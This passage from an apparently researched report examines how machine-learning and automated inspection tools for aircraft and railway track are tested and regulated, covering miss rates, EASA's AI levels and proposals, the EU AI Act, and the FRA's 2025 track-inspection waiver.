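MLEAP itself warns against relying on a 95% accuracy figure without examining the other 5%. Overall accuracy would be the same whether the errors were all shallow dents that the manual permits, which may not matter much, or mostly lightning strikes photographed outdoors at night. In the second case, the software would fail at a job that airlines particularly want drones to do.

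The researchers trained several versions of YOLO, a common object-detection network, and compared their precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported damage that is real. Recall is the share of real damage that the software reports, so the miss rate is one minus the recall. EASA describes a gap between the test cases' results and what industry expected.

MLEAP also looked for generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model could do on new data than in testing, provided that certain assumptions about the data hold. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, such as the network in the damage detector. Developers of such software therefore have to rely mainly on trials with photographs the model has not seen. Outsiders cannot repeat the project's trials because it does not share the aircraft photographs with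 third parties.

### Ultrasonic scans of composite panels

Researchers have published more detail about software that inspects composite structures, though mostly in factories. Ultrasound can reveal porosity (small gas pockets), separated layers and foreign material inside a panel. In *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data*, Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on scans of Airbus A380 panels made from layers of aluminium and glass fibre. Of 343 scans, 99 contained at least one defect, and most of the defects were porosity. Experts had marked the defects with the help of the manufacturer's inspection reports.

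Prakash and colleagues assessed their classifier with a probability-of-detection function, which few earlier researchers had done. Their survey table covers 23 earlier studies of machine learning on inspection data, including some from outside aviation. For most of these studies, it lists accuracy or a similar overall score, and it lists an a90/95 for only one (2.1 mm in stainless steel).

A later study at the University of Strathclyde counted how many known defects were missed (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025, *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*). The researchers scanned two carbon-fibre panels with an ultrasonic probe on a robot arm. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft structures, had built 36 artificial defects into the panels by embedding pieces of plastic. The company also helped fund the research, and one of its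 staff was an author.

The researchers used three models. An anomaly detector, trained only on flaw-free material, reconstructs each cross-section of the panel and flags those it reconstructs badly. An object detector, trained on simulated flaws, draws boxes on a top-down map of the panel. A volume model processes the full three-dimensional scan, predicts the next value along each signal, and flags values that differ too much from the prediction.

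| Arrangement | Defects missed, out of 36 | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector alone | 3 | 7 |
| Object detector alone | 0 | 4 |
| Volume model alone | 0 | 9 |
| Anomaly and object detectors, with a person to settle disagreements | 0 | 11 for the person to reject |
| All three models, with no person | 0 | 0 |

Two of the anomaly detector's misses were at the back of the thickest part of a panel, where the defect's echo almost merged with the echo from the back wall, which the software removes before it looks for anomalies. In the third, the scan recorded only part of a 5 mm defect because two passes of the probe did not overlap enough.

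With two models, the system automatically accepts a defect if both flag it. If only one model flags an area, a person reviews it. Of the 14 such areas on these panels, three were real defects. The study does not report testing reviewers on these areas, so its score of zero misses is correct only if the reviewer would recognise all three defects.

The last arrangement uses the volume model to resolve the disputed areas, so a defect is accepted only if at least two of the three models find it. This removed every false call. It could also reject a real defect that only one model found, but it rejected none here because the object detector and the volume model each found all 36.

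Neither arrangement can catch a defect that the first two models both miss, because no person or third model then checks that area. The perfect scores therefore depend heavily on the object detector, the only one of the two that missed no defects.

Tunukovic and colleagues report that combining three models improved the F1 score, which balances precision against recall, by up to 17.2%. That maximum is relative to the volume model on the second panel, the weakest result for any single model. Relative to the object detector, the combined system gained about 4 points on one panel and 8 on the other, entirely by removing four false calls.

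Finding all 36 defects would demonstrate a detection rate of at least 92%, with 95% confidence, only if the defects were independent and like those the inspection will meet in service. However, 24 of the 36 were identical plastic squares in a single panel. The squares were still small enough to make a useful test, because each covered 36 mm², while Spirit's limits for separated layers range from 60 to 500 mm², depending on where the damage is.

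The three-model system took 94 seconds to analyse one panel and 57 seconds to analyse the other. The researchers compare this with the roughly 40 minutes a person takes to inspect a part about twice the size, but they did not time anyone on these panels or measure how many of the defects a person would find. They cite an earlier comparison in which a model found every defect and three human operators made more false calls than the model. Individual results vary too widely for three operators to represent inspectors.

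The test also left out porosity, the most common defect in the A380 scans. Inspectors often recognise porosity because it weakens the echo from the back wall, but the anomaly detector discards that echo. The detector sets its threshold at one and a half times the median error for the whole scan, on the assumption that most of the panel is sound. Porosity in more than half of the cross-sections would raise the median, and therefore the threshold, so the software could miss the defect.

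## The European aviation regulator's rules for AI that advises an inspector

EASA would have to decide how much evidence to ask for before an airline could use software like this in a European hangar. The agency's clearest account of this is a worked example in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA wrote the paper to show developers what it expects to require before binding rules are ready, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

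### A thermal camera that gives advice

The example concerns thermography, which inspectors use on composite parts. They typically warm the part and photograph it with an infrared camera in a colder room. Water trapped in a honeycomb core, or a layer that has come loose, stores and conducts heat differently from sound material, so it appears as a patch in the image.

EASA imagines portable test equipment with software that marks suspicious areas and reports the type and severity of the damage. The software could also identify which part of the aircraft the picture shows, then display earlier repairs and the allowable damage size, which inspectors now look up in handbooks. EASA does not name a product or give a miss rate.

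The inspector then has to decide whether the structure has no defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer inspection or a repair before the aircraft returns to service. EASA classes the software as Level 1B, "human assistance", because it supports this decision. Software that supplied information without suggesting a decision would be Level 1A. The difference between the levels can be small: in another EASA example, the level of a program that predicts corrosion depends on whether it sends the engineer regular status reports or a warning when one area passes a threshold.

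The inspector keeps the final decision and the sign-off. EASA says more automation would be technically possible later, but would require changes to the regulations and to the current philosophy of maintenance. It expects software to be more consistent than people, because much maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over the day. It doesn't claim that people read thermal images better than software does.

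### Is a trained model like a calibrated instrument?

EASA argues that existing rules on inspection instruments could also cover a model. Point M.A.608 of the European maintenance rules requires organisations to control their tools and calibrate them to an officially recognised standard. In NDT, that standard is one or more test pieces with an artificial defect that the aircraft's manufacturer specifies. The inspector uses that defect to adjust the instrument, as with the reference piece in the fastener-hole inspection.

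According to EASA, the "very same philosophy" applies to machine learning. The manufacturer would define a data set, and the user would train the model on it and then demonstrate that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. Each configuration could inspect only the structures it was meant for, much as an inspector is qualified only for certain methods.

That restriction is sensible, but the analogy with calibration is weak. An eddy-current instrument that responds to a small notch should respond more strongly to a larger one in the same place, but a neural network's score doesn't have to rise with defect size. Passing every standard sample shows only that the model can classify those samples, and if it was trained on the same samples, it can pass by memorising them. EASA presumably doesn't intend the training samples to be reused for testing, since elsewhere in the same paper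 it defines a test data set as independent of the training data, but the worked example never mentions separate samples.

Even separate samples would prove little if there were only a few, and their artificial defects may not look like damage from service.

Asking the user to do the training also creates a problem. Calibration adjusts a few settings, while training can set millions of weights, usually from a random starting point. Two workshops could train on the same data, pass the same samples and still end up with models that miss different defects, so each model would need its own trial. A developer could avoid this by training and freezing one version for everybody. Workshops could still use the standard samples to check daily that the camera and software are working.

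M.A.608 also lets an organisation replace the tool specified in the maintenance instructions with a verified equivalent listed in its own manual. EASA concludes that this "implicitly allows" AI equipment with equivalent detection capability, if the organisation can demonstrate the equivalence to the approving authority. On this reading, a European maintenance organisation could use an AI tool without any new rule on AI, much as Delta added drones to its maintenance manual in America.

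The software may not affect the infrared camera's performance, but it changes where the inspector looks. A fair comparison would therefore test inspectors on the same damaged and sound parts with and without the software's advice, and report the a90/95 and false calls for both conditions.

### Complacency and safety management

EASA recognises that inspectors may rely too much on the software. If they are very confident in it and it classifies a detail as sound, they "may not check as thoroughly as today". It adds that many inspections are part of damage tolerance, so a missed defect can affect safety. But it argues that when a human makes the final decision, these risks arise in combination with human factors, "for which safety management systems are already in place".

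A safety management system is an organisation's arrangement for reporting hazards, investigating them and correcting what went wrong. It depends heavily on someone noticing a problem. If an inspector accepts a clean result from the software and misses a defect, the record shows a completed inspection with no findings, just as it would for a sound part. Nobody has anything to report until a later inspection finds the damage or the part fails. An inspector dismissed two indications nearly five years before the engine failure on United flight 328 led investigators to them.

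Even with the same software, procedure and signature, the size of the risk depends on how carefully inspectors check. Suppose the software misses 10% of defects, an unaided inspector misses 20%, their errors are independent, and the inspector accepts every real defect that the software marks. If the inspector examines the unmarked areas as carefully as before, together they miss 2% of defects. If the inspector trusts the software completely in half of the cases, they miss 6%, and if the inspector does so every time, they miss 10%.

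A 10% miss rate is still better than the unaided inspector's 20%, so some reliance on good software may be harmless. But if the software missed 30% of defects, inspectors who trusted it completely would miss more than they did without it. An organisation could detect this reliance through its existing safety management only if it tested for it, for example by giving inspectors images of known damage without the software's marks and counting how many defects they caught. EASA's example doesn't include such a test.

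EASA has since put more weight on over-reliance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a clear and workable role. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show over-reliance moving from the ethics part of EASA's framework to the human factors part. That seems a better place for it, because developers can test for over-reliance and design against it.

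### The levels, from 0 to 3

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has relative to the human user. Its September 2026 paper defines the four main levels. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains the sublevels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In the table, only the 1B inspection example comes from EASA, and the others are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible use in inspection |
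|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Compiling statistics on paint wear across a fleet |
| 1A | Gives a person information | Identifying the part of the aircraft in a picture |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Marking likely damage and its severity |
| 2A and 2B | Makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person | Clearing images while an inspector supervises and can reopen them |
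| 3A | Decides, but a person can override it | Clearing images that nobody normally opens |
| 3B | Decides, and nobody can override it | Accepting a part with no human able to intervene |

Triage software is hard to classify because it picks out images for an inspector but also decides that nobody needs to see the others. Under EASA's definitions that is an automatic decision, which would put triage in Level 2 at least. If no one is realistically going to open the cleared images, it looks more like Level 3. Donecle's plan to let software assess the "easy images" would therefore be a bigger regulatory step than it sounds.

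It may also be slower. Mitchell says EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. Donecle's chief executive expects fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks around 2028. That date is possible only if EASA classifies those tasks as Level 1 or approves them well ahead of its own forecast.

The level does not measure how much harm an error could cause. A Level 1B tool might look for cosmetic scratches or for cracks that could bring down an aircraft. EASA says safety impact is an additional criterion in its framework for setting assurance requirements.

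### What the November 2025 proposal would require

EASA took its first step from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA hopes will eventually allow AI in many areas of aviation. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

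Developers would have to define each system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it will work, and show that their training, validation and test data represent those conditions. They would also have to keep the three data sets independent and make the data traceable. A workshop that trained and tested a model on the same standard samples would fail the independence requirement. For thermography, the domain might include the material, the type of camera and the temperature difference between the part and the room. The software would have to reject any image from outside that domain or warn the inspector.

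The assurance requirements cover development, tests of performance and robustness, and monitoring in service. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. To notice a rise in missed defects, they would probably have to run known defects through the system, as nuclear plants could. Models could not learn while in use. Developers would train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. These limits are close to ENIQ's rule that plants must use a frozen model.

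EASA also wants users to understand a system's limits and be able to intervene safely. Explanations help with this only when the software has marked something. It can highlight the pixels that led it to mark a patch, and the inspector may then recognise a reflection or a smear of sealant. Missed defects come with no explanation, so an inspector would probably gain more from knowing which kinds of damage the software tends to miss.

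The proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system may be. If EASA considers the software as critical as the inspection, a tool that looks for cracks in primary structure might exceed the limit. If EASA assumes that the inspector will catch the software's errors, the same tool might qualify easily, but the classification would then rely on the untested reply about complacency.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, including maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks that interpret inspection data. EASA's approach could allow them if the developer has good data and test results. A blind trial is more useful for measuring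 missed defects than a model people can understand, and human inspectors can't fully explain how they notice a crack either. The pilots' argument is stronger for accident investigations, because investigators need to know why the software missed a defect. Saved images, outputs and version numbers would give investigators much of the information they need.

### What has happened since

Comments on the notice closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA also plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, including maintenance, but that had not appeared either. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 1321/2014, which contains Part-145, among the rules to amend and maintenance organisations among those affected. Until those amendments take effect,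 an organisation that wants to use an AI inspection tool has to rely on existing provisions, such as the one on equivalent tools.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA still listed it as a proposal in early December. The proposal adds Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent, and extends the guidance to symbolic AI and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

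Symbolic AI is relevant to inspection because most of the software that reads steam-generator data consists of expert systems, which Waller counts as a form of AI. An aircraft inspection program that followed written rules could therefore come under EASA's AI guidance even if it used no machine learning.

### How the EU's AI Act reaches a hangar

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that these requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. This duty falls on the rule-makers, so the requirements would affect a maintenance firm indirectly, through rules such as Part-145. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt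 to adapt the requirements to aviation.

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744. For aviation, the Omnibus widened the scope of Article 108 without changing how it works. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new text, says that seven more articles of the aviation regulation gain the same paragraph. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists them as Articles 27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53. Article 108 already covered Article 17, on airworthiness rules, so the additions make little difference to inspection software. Aviation also keeps its own authorities and conformity assessments, according to the commentary.

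The changes to Article 108 took effect on 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into products to August 2028, but aviation's requirements will come through aviation rules, on EASA's timetable.

It isn't clear whether a hangar tool counts as a safety component. Springlex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces the earlier definition, under which a safety component is part of a product or AI system and either fulfils a safety function for it or endangers people or property if it fails. A thermal camera on a trolley is not part of the aircraft, but its software might be a component of the test equipment, and a missed defect could endanger people. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), the Omnibus narrowed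 the definition to exclude systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance.

A vendor would have a weak case that advising an inspector is general assistance if its tool is meant to find dangerous damage, and a stronger case if the tool only labels pictures. EASA can regulate both kinds of tool whether or not that case succeeds, because its rulemaking task extends to fields of aviation beyond those in Article 108.

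### When does a tool need qualification?

EASA's September 2026 paper says that authorities should decide by risk whether an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification. Tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. ENIQ, by contrast, wants a model qualified for every use, even as a second reader, because the model's results may influence the analyst.

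EASA's principle is already used for aircraft software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. This works well when engineers can examine the output. For instance, they can review and test computer code regardless of how a tool generated it.

When a detection tool marks a patch, the inspector can check that patch, perhaps with ultrasound. But the only full check of an unmarked area is to inspect all of it as if the software did not exist. The tool therefore saves little or no searching time if someone verifies all of its output.

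The word "independently" sets an equally demanding requirement. EASA's case for skipping qualification is reasonable if the airline adopts the safeguards suggested earlier for a second reader, under which inspectors record their findings first and the software can only add to them.

In EASA's thermography example, however, nothing hides the marks until then. An inspector who sees them from the start knows the software's conclusion before forming one, and may search the marked areas more closely than the others. Pratt & Whitney's reviewers likewise knew the original reading when they re-examined the images of the flight 328 blade, and they accepted it. An inspector working this way does check the software, but not independently, so ENIQ's position is safer.

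Regulators could settle particular cases by experiment. They could have one group of inspectors use the software on images where it misses known defects, and have a comparable group read the same images without it. If the unaided group found 80 of every 100 defects and the group with software found 60, inspectors using the software would be catching a quarter fewer of its misses than inspectors reading independently. A tool would qualify for the exemption only if the two groups' results were close in a trial large enough to detect a difference.

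The two bodies also use "qualification" somewhat differently. ENIQ means a demonstration for the whole inspection system, while EASA is discussing the tool. EASA also says in its paper that the filter should be specific to each field, and Waller lists work on AI-based tools separately from the main rulemaking. EASA could still decide that, for defect detection, a person who has seen the result does not count as an independent check.

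### The American roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA has not proposed a general set of AI rules, as EASA has. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for working within existing aviation requirements and moving in small steps. EASA's levels rank systems by their authority relative to people, while the FAA mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which has stopped changing, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Both agencies treat a frozen model as the easier case. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people and organisations that build and use it.

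For an American airline, the practical route is still to show the FAA that a particular method is acceptable, as Delta did with its drones. This can be quicker than waiting for general rules, but the standard of evidence may differ from case to case. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, a consultancy, argues in *Does EASA’s AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response???* that Europe is positioning itself to set the de facto global standard. Manufacturers that sell in both markets would have good reason to design for Europe's more detailed rules, but those are still only proposals.

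Both agencies want to draw on industry standards. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EASA's March 2024 paper described the work as under way, and in November 2025 Waller still listed the committee among the agency's partners. The standard covers the development and approval of aeronautical products that contain AI. It could give a thermal camera maker a recognised process for managing data and testing a model, but an airline would still need a trial with its own inspectors to find out how many defects they miss when the software's marks are on the screen.

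## The US waiver that trades some human track inspections for automated ones

Under Delta's drone approval, a person still looks at every photograph. The US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), has gone further and let automation replace part of a required human inspection. Under a decision letter of 5 December 2025, railroads may inspect busy track by eye once a week instead of twice if they also run an automated measuring system over it at least once a month (FRA, 2025).

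The system measures track geometry, meaning the position of the rails, and need not use machine learning. Optical and inertial sensors on a locomotive or wagon record the gauge (the distance between the rails), how straight and level the rails are, and the difference in height between them. A computer compares the readings with fixed limits in the federal track rules. The system can therefore detect only defects that show up in those measurements, while the inspectors it partly replaces also look for rotten ties (the sleepers under the rails), cracked joints, poor drainage and many other problems.

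The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives the tolerance of geometry systems for gauge as 0.04 inches, about a millimetre. An inspector on foot with high-quality hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch. Inspectors riding in a road-rail vehicle can easily see large deviations, but have to get out to measure small ones.

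### Seven years of tests and lawsuits

FRA rules require qualified people to inspect track on foot or from a slow-moving vehicle, twice a week on busier and faster main lines. The rules have never stopped railroads from adding geometry runs, which every large freight railroad already makes, so railroads needed a waiver only to drop human inspections. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) described the waiver as a way to "complement visual track inspections with innovative technology", but the union SMART-TD pointed out in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) that railroads could do that without one.

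Some commuter railroads made a similar trade long ago. The Long Island Rail Road has a waiver from the 1970s that lets it inspect track visually once a week if it also runs a staffed geometry car every quarter.

In September 2018 the FRA let BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, test a new mix of automated and visual inspections on about 1,348 miles of track, mainly in Nebraska and Wyoming. BNSF cut visual inspections further in each phase and had to meet stricter safety benchmarks before starting the next. Five more railroads later ran their own programs.

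The track inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), challenged the BNSF test in court and lost. In *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation* (2019), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FRA's argument that it could not test a new inspection schedule while keeping the old one. That is true of some effects, such as how inspectors use the time they save. But a railroad could have estimated the loss from dropping the second weekly inspection, without adding risk, by keeping both inspections and counting the defects that only the second one caught.

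CSX never went below the required frequency of visual inspections during its 32-month program, making at least two a week, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023). Several other railroads also kept to the required frequency. The programs therefore produced plenty of evidence about geometry systems but much less about what happens when people inspect less often.

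In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver for its test lines and its Chicago to Los Angeles route. In 2022 the agency refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern and an extension of BNSF's waiver to more lines. It told BNSF that an advisory committee, which included railroads and unions, was still studying the question. The committee's working group met 11 times, and its task ended in March 2024 without a consensus.

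BNSF sued when the FRA refused to expand its waiver, and won twice. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Jerry Smith (2023) wrote for a federal appeals court that the agency had barely explained its decision. After the FRA tried again to justify the refusal, Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, ordered it to expand the waiver. The FRA had wanted BNSF to show that an expansion would improve safety, but the statute requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". Another judge on the panel, James Graves, agreed that the refusal was unjustified but thought the court should not have ordered the expansion.

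The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then took a different approach in its proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections*, published in October 2024. The rule would have required railroads to make at least three geometry runs a year on most main lines and keep all their visual inspections, for which the agency said the system was "not a substitute". The FRA granted the waiver a little over a year later, under a new administration.

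### What the railroads asked for

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, applied for the waiver in April 2025. The FRA granted part of the request and opened the waiver to all railroads, including commuter lines.

| | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry run | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for acting on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
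| Deadline for acting on a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| When defects exceed the limits | Up to two months before normal visual inspections resume | Normal visual inspections resume the next inspection week |

Railroads normally inspect a busy main line visually 104 times a year. They asked to reduce that to 24, and the waiver allows them to reduce it to 52 if they also make at least 12 automated track geometry runs. At those minimums, the waiver removes more than four human inspections for each automated run it requires, and railroads were already making some of those runs voluntarily.

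### The limits that restore human inspection

US rules divide track into classes, with higher classes allowing faster trains but smaller deviations in geometry. Under the waiver, a reading counts as a geometry defect if the track would have to drop at least one class to comply with the rules, and as a serious defect if it would have to drop two or more.

Railroads must keep geometry defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and serious defects at or below 0.1 per 100 miles. If a group of lines exceeds either limit, the railroad must return to the normal visual inspection schedule on those lines until both rates are back within the limits.

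These limits look demanding. The Federal Railroad Administration's own geometry cars found between 4.5 and 5.1 exceptions per 100 miles surveyed in each year from 2022 to 2024 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), although the agency may define an exception differently in these figures.

However, railroads propose how to group their lines, and a large group can mask a line with many defects. Suppose a 100-mile line has ten defects and another 900 miles of track has nine. On its own, the first line has five times the permitted rate. Grouped together, the lines have 1.9 defects per 100 miles, so the railroad can keep reduced inspections on all of them. By contrast, in a group of only 500 miles, one serious defect is enough to exceed the second limit.

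A railroad could also lower its defect count without repairing anything by slowing trains on a line before the geometry car arrives, because the looser limits of a lower track class would then apply. The FRA encourages railroads to use speed restrictions that reduce risk, but forbids them from imposing a blanket restriction for the run and lifting it afterwards without doing maintenance.

Both limits count only geometry defects, which is a more basic weakness. If cracked joints became more common because inspectors came half as often, neither figure would necessarily rise, and the normal schedule would not automatically return. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a metric for defects found by visual inspection. The new waiver requires railroads to report those defects every month but sets no limit on them. A limit on the total would not work well, since inspectors who make fewer visits may find fewer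 defects. The number found per inspection would be more informative.

The FRA can pause the waiver over safety concerns even if a railroad meets every condition. It also plans to publish the monthly reports with its own analysis, so outsiders should be able to look for such changes.

### When the repair clock starts

A reviewer trained and qualified by the railroad must review all the geometry data. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous. For example, the gauge reading can jump at a frog, the V-shaped piece where two rails cross, even when the track is sound. Staff must then verify every defect on the track itself.

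Field verification exposes false calls, but not real defects that the reviewer has dismissed, because nobody has to measure those. The monthly reports do not have to include dismissed readings either. Under the 2024 proposal, a qualified employee would have had to sign for each change to the data and give the reason. That would have left a written record like the fan-blade records in which investigators found the word "paint".

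The railroad must protect trains, for instance by reducing their speed, as soon as it is notified of a serious defect, and within 24 hours for any other geometry defect. But it is notified only when the reviewer has validated the data. The FRA set no time limit for this review, requiring only that it happen promptly and "without unreasonable delay".

Suppose a geometry car passes an ordinary defect at noon on Friday and the reviewer validates the data at noon on Saturday. The railroad then has until noon on Sunday to act, and trains may cross the defect at full speed for 48 hours. Under the 2024 proposal, the railroad would have had until 1 p.m. on Friday, because the time limit would have started when the car passed the defect.

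While the request was pending, twelve senators noted in a letter that railroads must act immediately when a human inspector finds a defect (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2025). The FRA responded to such concerns by setting shorter deadlines than the railroads had requested, and said BNSF had met the same deadlines without trouble. Even so, a slow review would use up some of the time gained by detecting defects earlier.

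### Where 4.54 against 0.01 comes from

The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story, reports that during two years of testing, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while the technology and reduced inspections together found 4.54 on the test section. Both numbers had already appeared in the 2023 court opinion, where Smith attributed them to "observation by BNSF", so they are the railroad's own figures. Neither the opinion nor the news story explains how BNSF counted defects.

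BNSF was probably counting only geometry defects for both human and automated inspections. It had argued that the technology was more effective at "detecting geometry defects". At 0.01 defects per 100 miles, an inspector who covers 100 miles of track twice a week, or 10,400 miles a year, would report about one defect a year. That is hard to believe if the count includes every bad tie, missing fastener and cracked joint, but more plausible for small geometry deviations, which an inspector finds only by stopping to measure.

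On that reading, the comparison shows that machines find far more geometry defects than people do. The union agrees that automated cars find more defects, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. But the comparison gives no information about the defects that only people look for.

The way the rates are calculated may also exaggerate the difference. Suppose 12 defects a year appear on a 100-mile line, and people and machines both find every one. Monthly geometry runs would find 1 defect per 100 miles inspected. People inspecting twice a week would find 0.12, because they cover almost nine times the distance for the same 12 defects. If BNSF divided by miles inspected, this effect accounts for a small part of its 454-to-1 ratio. The ratio doesn't compare miss rates, since nobody knew how many defects the track really had.

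The railroads also use a lower figure. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) states that automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspections in one test, and Smith credits the same ratio to the FRA. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because a rate reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which gives ratios between about 300 and 900. The two comparisons must use different data or different ways of counting.

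Smith also repeated BNSF's claim that the technology can find internal defects in rails. Track geometry measurements cannot detect these defects, and FRA rules already require separate automated inspections for them.

### What a geometry car cannot see

The BMWED mainly objects that most kinds of track defect do not appear in geometry data. Its examples include cracked rails, rotting ties and vegetation growing into the path of trains. The senators counted 17 kinds of problem that inspectors look for besides geometry. They also quoted US accident investigators, who warned after a fatal 2021 Amtrak derailment in Joplin, Montana, that automated inspections should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

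The FRA largely agreed about the technology's limits. In 2023 it told Congress that no combination of available systems could detect every defect covered by its rules. It gave BNSF a list of things that automated inspection cannot directly detect, including drainage, tie condition, switches and defective joint bars (the plates that join two rails).

The union says automated inspection can detect 26% of track defects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The article does not explain the calculation. The waiver's limits cover six kinds of geometry condition, and six out of 23 (the six plus the senators' 17) is 26%. If the union calculated its figure this way, 26% is a share of defect types, not of the defects on the track or the derailments they cause.

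Mike Rush of the AAR told the Associated Press that track geometry shows whether the other components are working. If ties rot or the stone ballast beneath them shifts, the rails eventually move, and the system measures the movement. This argument is good for damage that builds up slowly, but much weaker for a joint bar that cracks and then breaks, or a tree that falls across the line, because the rails may stay in position until the accident. One CSX inspector told the World Socialist Web Site, an outlet openly opposed to the railroads, that the systems cannot detect defects that appear rapidly (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026).

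The AAR accepts that people are best at evaluating vegetation, frogs and turnouts. The railroads argue that weekly inspections will find such defects in time and leave inspectors more time for switches. Whether weekly is often enough depends on how fast a defect becomes dangerous, as with cracks in aircraft. If a crack takes five days to grow from visible to dangerous, inspectors who come every Monday and Thursday have at least one chance to see it, but those who come only on Mondays have no chance to see two in seven of these cracks.

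Norfolk Southern says conditions that the automated system can't detect improved during its 18-month test because inspectors could concentrate on them. This is the most relevant evidence the railroads have offered, but the news report gives no figures. The other results they cite concern only track geometry. BNSF reported a 63% fall in its geometry defect rate on the Chicago to Los Angeles route, and the AAR mentions reductions of 90% in some cases. Frequent geometry runs could produce these improvements even if railroads kept every visual inspection.

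The inspectors also objected that trains carrying the equipment tend to use the same tracks. The waiver partly addresses this by requiring monthly runs on all main tracks and sidings in the areas it covers, but not on crossovers or diverging routes.

### Cameras that use machine learning

Camera systems could cover some of what geometry cars miss. They photograph ties, fasteners and joints at speed, and many use machine learning to identify components or flag changes between runs. BNSF's 2018 test included an optical system to supplement visual inspections. But the FRA said in its 2023 report that these systems had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections. That assessment is more than three years old, so current systems may perform better.

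Under the 2025 waiver, railroads may submit camera data and automated tie grades each month, but these results do not count towards the defect limits or allow a railroad to drop further inspections. The FRA has let a measuring system replace some visual inspections, while the machine-learning systems that look for the same defects as people remain supplementary.

Camera systems are also harder to validate. Staff can check a gauge reading by remeasuring the spot with a hand tool, and the standard that applies under the waiver requires repeated geometry runs to agree within an eighth of an inch. But two camera runs could agree because the software missed the same cracked joint bar both times. As with drones, a railroad would need to test the cameras on known defects to learn how many they miss.

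### Since July 2026

CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026 on more than 3,000 route miles, including parts of the busy I-95 corridor. According to Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, CSX's equipment would include nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and a system mounted on a locomotive. No results from CSX appear to be public yet.

The union says Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October, after two earlier derailments there in 2026. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated runs only as a supplement. If so, the derailments are not evidence against reducing inspections. The FRA will not accept data from a railroad that still does all its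 scheduled visual inspections as proof that fewer are safe, so a good record there would not support reducing them either.

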